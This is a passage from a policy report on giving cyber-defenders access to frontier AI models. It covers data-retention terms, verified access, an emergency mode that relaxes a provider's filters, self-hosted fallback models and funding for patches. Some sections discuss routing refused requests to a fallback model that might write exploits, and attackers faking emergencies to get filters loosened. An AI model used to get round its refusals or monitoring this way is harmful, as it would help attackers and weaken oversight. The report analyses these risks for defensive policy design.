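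The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) could shorten many of banks' legal reviews by describing a data-retention arrangement that its examiners would normally accept. Its framework for banks' use of AI is not binding, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) A bank may consider, among other points, how long data is kept, when it is deleted, how a vendor uses it and whether it crosses borders. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the framework neither forbids 30-day retention nor assures banks' lawyers that it is acceptable.

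PYMNTS's *OCC Recommends Banks Sharpen AI Defense Tactics* reports that the OCC found banks' early uses of generative AI were mostly for productivity and customer service, so security doesn't seem to have been a main early use. At a hearing on 1 December, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve told Congress that the Fed works closely with banks to understand how they use AI to find and patch flaws. Bracken's account of her testimony gives no figures for how many banks do this or how much faster they patch.

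### Seven proposals

The table matches each proposal with the barrier it would remove.

| Policy | Barrier | Who must act | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standard and outside audits for customer-held logs | Distrust of data terms | AI providers, auditors and regulators | Large banks asked for such logs |
| Verified access without provider retention | Having to choose between data protection and fewer refusals | AI providers | OpenAI allows it, and Anthropic does for some customers |
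| Emergency mode for incident responders | Refusals and slow approval during an intrusion | AI providers, and organisations that register early | Mainly Hugging Face's blocked investigation |
| Tested self-hosted fallback | Refusals and sudden loss of a hosted model | Each organisation | Hugging Face's switch to GLM 5.2 |
| Model shared by a sector | Cost of hardware and specialists | Industry groups | None yet; the idea is speculative |
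| Defender-first window tied to installed patches | Release before defenders are protected | AI developers and software makers | A mathematical model |
| Paid help with repairs | Shortage of people and money | Governments, AI companies and large software users | The open-source backlog |

### Audited logs and verified access

Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems for customer-held logs differ in what an alert reveals and who receives it. A bank that uses both must have its lawyers study both, and then study them again when either company changes its terms. A common standard would settle the points that matter most to customers:

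- what information leaves the customer's storage
- how far back the monitoring software can search
- whether the provider can keep flagged text
- what happens when nobody answers an alert

An outside auditor could then check the running system. For example, the auditor could use a test account to send prompts containing unique made-up phrases, then search the provider's computers for those phrases after the transfer. Finding one would show that the provider had kept a copy. The test would have to include flagged prompts, since a provider is most likely to keep those.

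The provider would probably pay for the audit and pass on the cost. It would also have a reason to choose a lenient auditor, so regulators or customers should set the tests. The biggest customers could also write a standard that only they can meet. For example, a rule that someone must answer alerts within an hour would suit a bank with staff on duty all night but exclude a credit union without night staff.

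Some customers can already get verified access without the provider retaining their data. The lack of this option mostly affects small firms that buy a scanner from a security company, because Anthropic requires data retention for such products. Anthropic could fix this by letting the security company or its client hold the logs.

The drawback would be weaker detection of misuse by approved users. A dishonest employee with verified access, or someone who stole a verified employee's login, could do more harm than an ordinary customer. Secure logins and limits on the number of users reduce this risk.

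Large financial firms have had the least trouble getting access to frontier models. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that had joined its verified access programme by April. Eight are banks or other financial firms, most of the rest sell technology or security, and none is a hospital or a utility.

### An emergency mode for incident responders

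An organisation that discovers an intruder on a Saturday can't wait two working days for approval. Under an emergency mode, it would register with the AI provider in advance and name the people allowed to ask for help. During an incident, one of them would call the provider. The provider would ring back on a number it already held, since the intruder might control the organisation's email. It would then relax its filters for, say, 72 hours, and later review how the organisation had used the model.

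The earlier rule for refusals shows why a provider might accept more risk in an emergency. In that example, the provider should refuse when more than about one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker. If help is worth twenty times as much during a break-in, that threshold rises to one in 51. If the mode also covers only analysis of logs and malware, and this cuts the possible harm by nine tenths, the threshold rises to one in six.

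Criminals would try to fake emergencies, perhaps from inside a company they had just hacked. Limiting the emergency mode to analysis would give them little they couldn't get from an open-weight model. The main expense would be staff to take calls at any hour, though a provider whose staff already investigate abuse around the clock could have them take these calls too.

It isn't known how many investigations an emergency mode for registered responders would speed up. More accurate filters would also help responders who never registered, so the emergency mode is best seen as a stopgap until the filters improve.

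### Fallback models and shared models

Aspen Digital notes that organisations now have to plan for losing access to a hosted model. A self-hosted fallback needs testing before an intrusion, to confirm that the software starts and that the model can read the company's logs.

A security team could test GLM-5.3 cheaply by giving it the logs of an old incident and comparing its answers with what investigators eventually learned. At the earlier rate of $3 per chip-hour, the four chips it would need cost $288 for a day, which is less than the staff time would cost.

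Cisco Talos warns that when a gateway passes refused requests to the fallback model, the two models may interpret the same request differently. Automatic rerouting would also help a dishonest employee, whose refused request for an exploit would go to a model that might write one. The company should therefore limit who can use the fallback model and keep its own records.

A small organisation may not know which model to choose. Aspen Digital proposes that CISA publish a catalogue of open and closed models, along with the software needed to run them. Candidates include a tool Capital One has released that looks for flaws in source code, and small open-weight models Cisco has made for verified defenders. But a list alone could make matters worse, because many defenders have no experience of judging a model's findings. Aspen Digital wants the catalogue to come with worked examples, advice on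 checking results, and training. The June order would let CISA start on this without a new law.

For organisations that can't run a fallback alone, Cisco Talos raises the idea of a model shared by a whole sector. Many industries already have groups that exchange warnings about attacks, and such a group could also pay for a model and decide how members may use it. The smallest Kimi K3 set-up in the earlier example, with two engineers, cost about $610,000 a year, or about $6,100 each if 100 hospitals shared it.

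When hospitals buy model capacity as a group, the saving depends on members needing the model at different times. If a group of 100 hospitals buys enough capacity for five at once, and one flaw affects all 100 on the same day, each gets a twentieth of what it needs. The group could reserve extra machines for such days, but other industries might be trying to rent them too.

Members would also have to agree on rules, as Cisco Talos points out, including whether the model may write exploits. A hospital that sends its logs to a shared model is still giving sensitive data to an outsider, and a single server that handled 100 hospitals' security records would be a valuable target for an extortion gang. The group would need strict limits on storage to avoid recreating the barrier it was meant to remove.

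### Ending a head start when the patches are in

Selected defenders usually get early access to a new model for a fixed period or until its developer decides to release it. A developer could instead continue early access until those defenders had installed the fixes, and end it sooner if attackers got a comparable model, since secrecy would then have little further value.

Commey doesn't analyse this rule, but the same model can. Defenders would succeed as often as with a window that never closes, which in the earlier table was 72% of the time if they need about five months on average and 34% if they need two years. If they deploy at a rate of μ a year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ_S, then:

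average length of the window = 1 / (μ + λ_S) years

Under the rule, the window lasts three and a half months for the faster defenders and just over eight months for the slower ones. Fixed windows of six months and a year, respectively, would last longer and succeed less often. The rule does better because it never releases the model just before defenders finish or holds it back after the race is over.

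AI developers can't see when a criminal group finds a substitute for their model, but they could use the release of an open-weight model with similar test results as a rough signal. They would also need to decide how many organisations must install a fix, because the slowest of 200 organisations might take years. A browser maker can count how many copies have updated, but nobody has such a count for the control systems of water utilities.

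Companies could abuse the rule. One with early access might delay its reports to keep an advantage over competitors, and a developer eager to sell its model might count a patch as installed when it had only been published. An outside body would have to check the figures. Every defender not selected for early access would have to wait in the meantime.

The June order sets no such condition. It creates a voluntary scheme in which the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can help the developer choose those partners. The government could favour its political friends, so it should publish the selection criteria. CSIS supports a 30-day review but wants the process to be as transparent as possible.

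### Paying for repairs

CSIS recommends that Congress fund security work for open-source software, small firms and local utilities. It reasons that these groups lack money, urgency and technical expertise, so good practices will spread to them slowly. Companies could also contribute, since most depend on open-source code.

So far, AI companies have mostly offered access to their models. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits for defenders, and Anthropic up to $100 million for the organisations in Project Glasswing. Credits remove the price barrier, but a maintainer can't use them to pay an engineer. OpenAI's first recipients included Trail of Bits and Calif, which pair models with human specialists, so some of its credits may lead to finished repairs.

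The open-source backlog gives a rough idea of what those repairs would cost. In November, 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. If each took ten hours to patch and review at $150 an hour, as in the earlier example, clearing them would cost $6.7 million and take about 45,000 hours, or roughly 25 engineers working for a year. New reports also outnumbered patches by about 18 a day, so keeping up would cost another $10 million a year. Difficult flaws could take several times as long, but even $50 million would be less than AI companies have offered in credits.

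Funding can't supply all the labour, because someone who knows a project must still review each change. Offers of help can also be malicious. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, planted by a contributor who had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust. A funding programme should therefore pay existing maintainers first, and let outsiders propose changes but not publish them.

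Small firms need local help with security. Aspen Digital describes a proposal to link the university security clinics, volunteer groups and regional monitoring centres that already support them. Paying these groups to run AI models for small firms would spare each firm from hiring its own expert. It would also give outsiders access to many firms' systems, so the groups would need the same background checks as any other security company.

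Governments can also set security requirements for the software they buy, which can help even people who will never use a frontier model. CSIS suggests that the White House agree on basic requirements with leading companies and apply them to all software sold to the federal government, starting six months later. A vendor that had to fix its product for a federal agency would usually ship the same fix to its other customers, such as water utilities. But some vendors would raise prices, and the largest might lobby for requirements that small competitors couldn't afford to meet.

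### The case for basic security first

Security experts told Axios in June that defending against AI-driven attacks doesn't require the most advanced models. Phil Venables argued that older models already find plenty of flaws. Morgan Adamski of PwC recommended limiting who can access which data, tightening control of user accounts, and improving how companies handle flaws. Venables works for a security investor and Adamski for a consultancy, but their advice doesn't depend on buying any particular product.

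Axios cites Verizon's finding that about a quarter of the attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved an exploited flaw. Even perfect patching would not stop the other three quarters, which often start with something simpler, such as a stolen password. Woodward and Rogoyski say that the AI-run campaigns they studied exploited familiar weaknesses, including unpatched systems and default passwords.

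A hospital with $105,000 could rent the chips to run GLM-5.3 for a year, or it could buy physical login keys for 1,000 employees at $50 each and have $55,000 left to replace old machines. The keys would probably prevent more harm, since they don't need a specialist to run them and they stop many attacks that begin with a stolen password.

Basic measures may matter more as attacks become cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate from March that one full attempt by a model to break into a simulated company network cost about £65. At that price, a criminal can try firms that were once too small to bother with. The same British study found that models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect, which is another reason to pay someone to monitor security alerts.

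But the argument is weaker for vendors of widely used software, because a hospital can't patch a flaw until the vendor has found it and written a fix. Mosk's study of Project Glasswing suggests that the newest model helped with this more than older models did. Attackers have also begun using AI to find unknown flaws, and good passwords don't stop all the attacks that exploit them.

Patching is becoming harder to do by hand. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 600 flaws in July, a record, and that organisations may have only hours to install an urgent patch. A model could compare a list of such flaws with a hospital's inventory and pick out the few that the hospital must patch that night. An older or open-weight model could probably do this, so the hospital would not need a frontier model.

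Most organisations should spend their next dollar on login security, patching and staff. Early access to the strongest models is more valuable to software makers and to security companies that serve many clients. The OCC recommends that banks use multifactor authentication and prompt patching alongside AI for defence, which is sensible for a bank that can afford all three.

### A hospital, a bank and an open-source project

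A regional hospital with four IT employees would gain little from free access to Mythos 5.2, because its first barrier is that nobody has time to run a model or act on the results. The law may be less of a barrier, since an agreement under the US health privacy law can cover hosted models.

Paid specialists would remove the staffing barrier for hospitals. A team of five at $200,000 each costs $1 million a year, or $50,000 per hospital if twenty hospitals share it. The team could apply for verified access to frontier models to provide a managed service, decide which patches each hospital needs first, and test a fallback model before an intrusion. It couldn't update a scanner whose manufacturer had never issued a fix, so the hospital would still have to isolate that machine.

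A large bank already has security engineers and money for tokens, so its first barrier is the contract. Its lawyers want to know whether Anthropic can keep flagged conversations, and what happens if Anthropic withdraws the bank's exemption from data retention after the bank has built its systems around Fable. A common standard with outside audits would settle how flagged conversations are handled. To guard against a withdrawn exemption, the bank needs a promise of notice, perhaps six months, before the data terms change. The provider should still be able to suspend a stolen account immediately.

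An open-source project might have 50 unanswered security reports and one volunteer, who can work ten hours a week. Its code is public, so data retention hardly matters, and donated credits could cover the price of a model. But if each repair takes ten hours, clearing the backlog would take almost a year, and a model that is better at finding flaws would add to it. Paying for the 500 hours at $150 an hour would cost $75,000. If the volunteer can't leave a day job, the money could pay a second engineer to prepare patches and tests, but the volunteer would still need time to review them.
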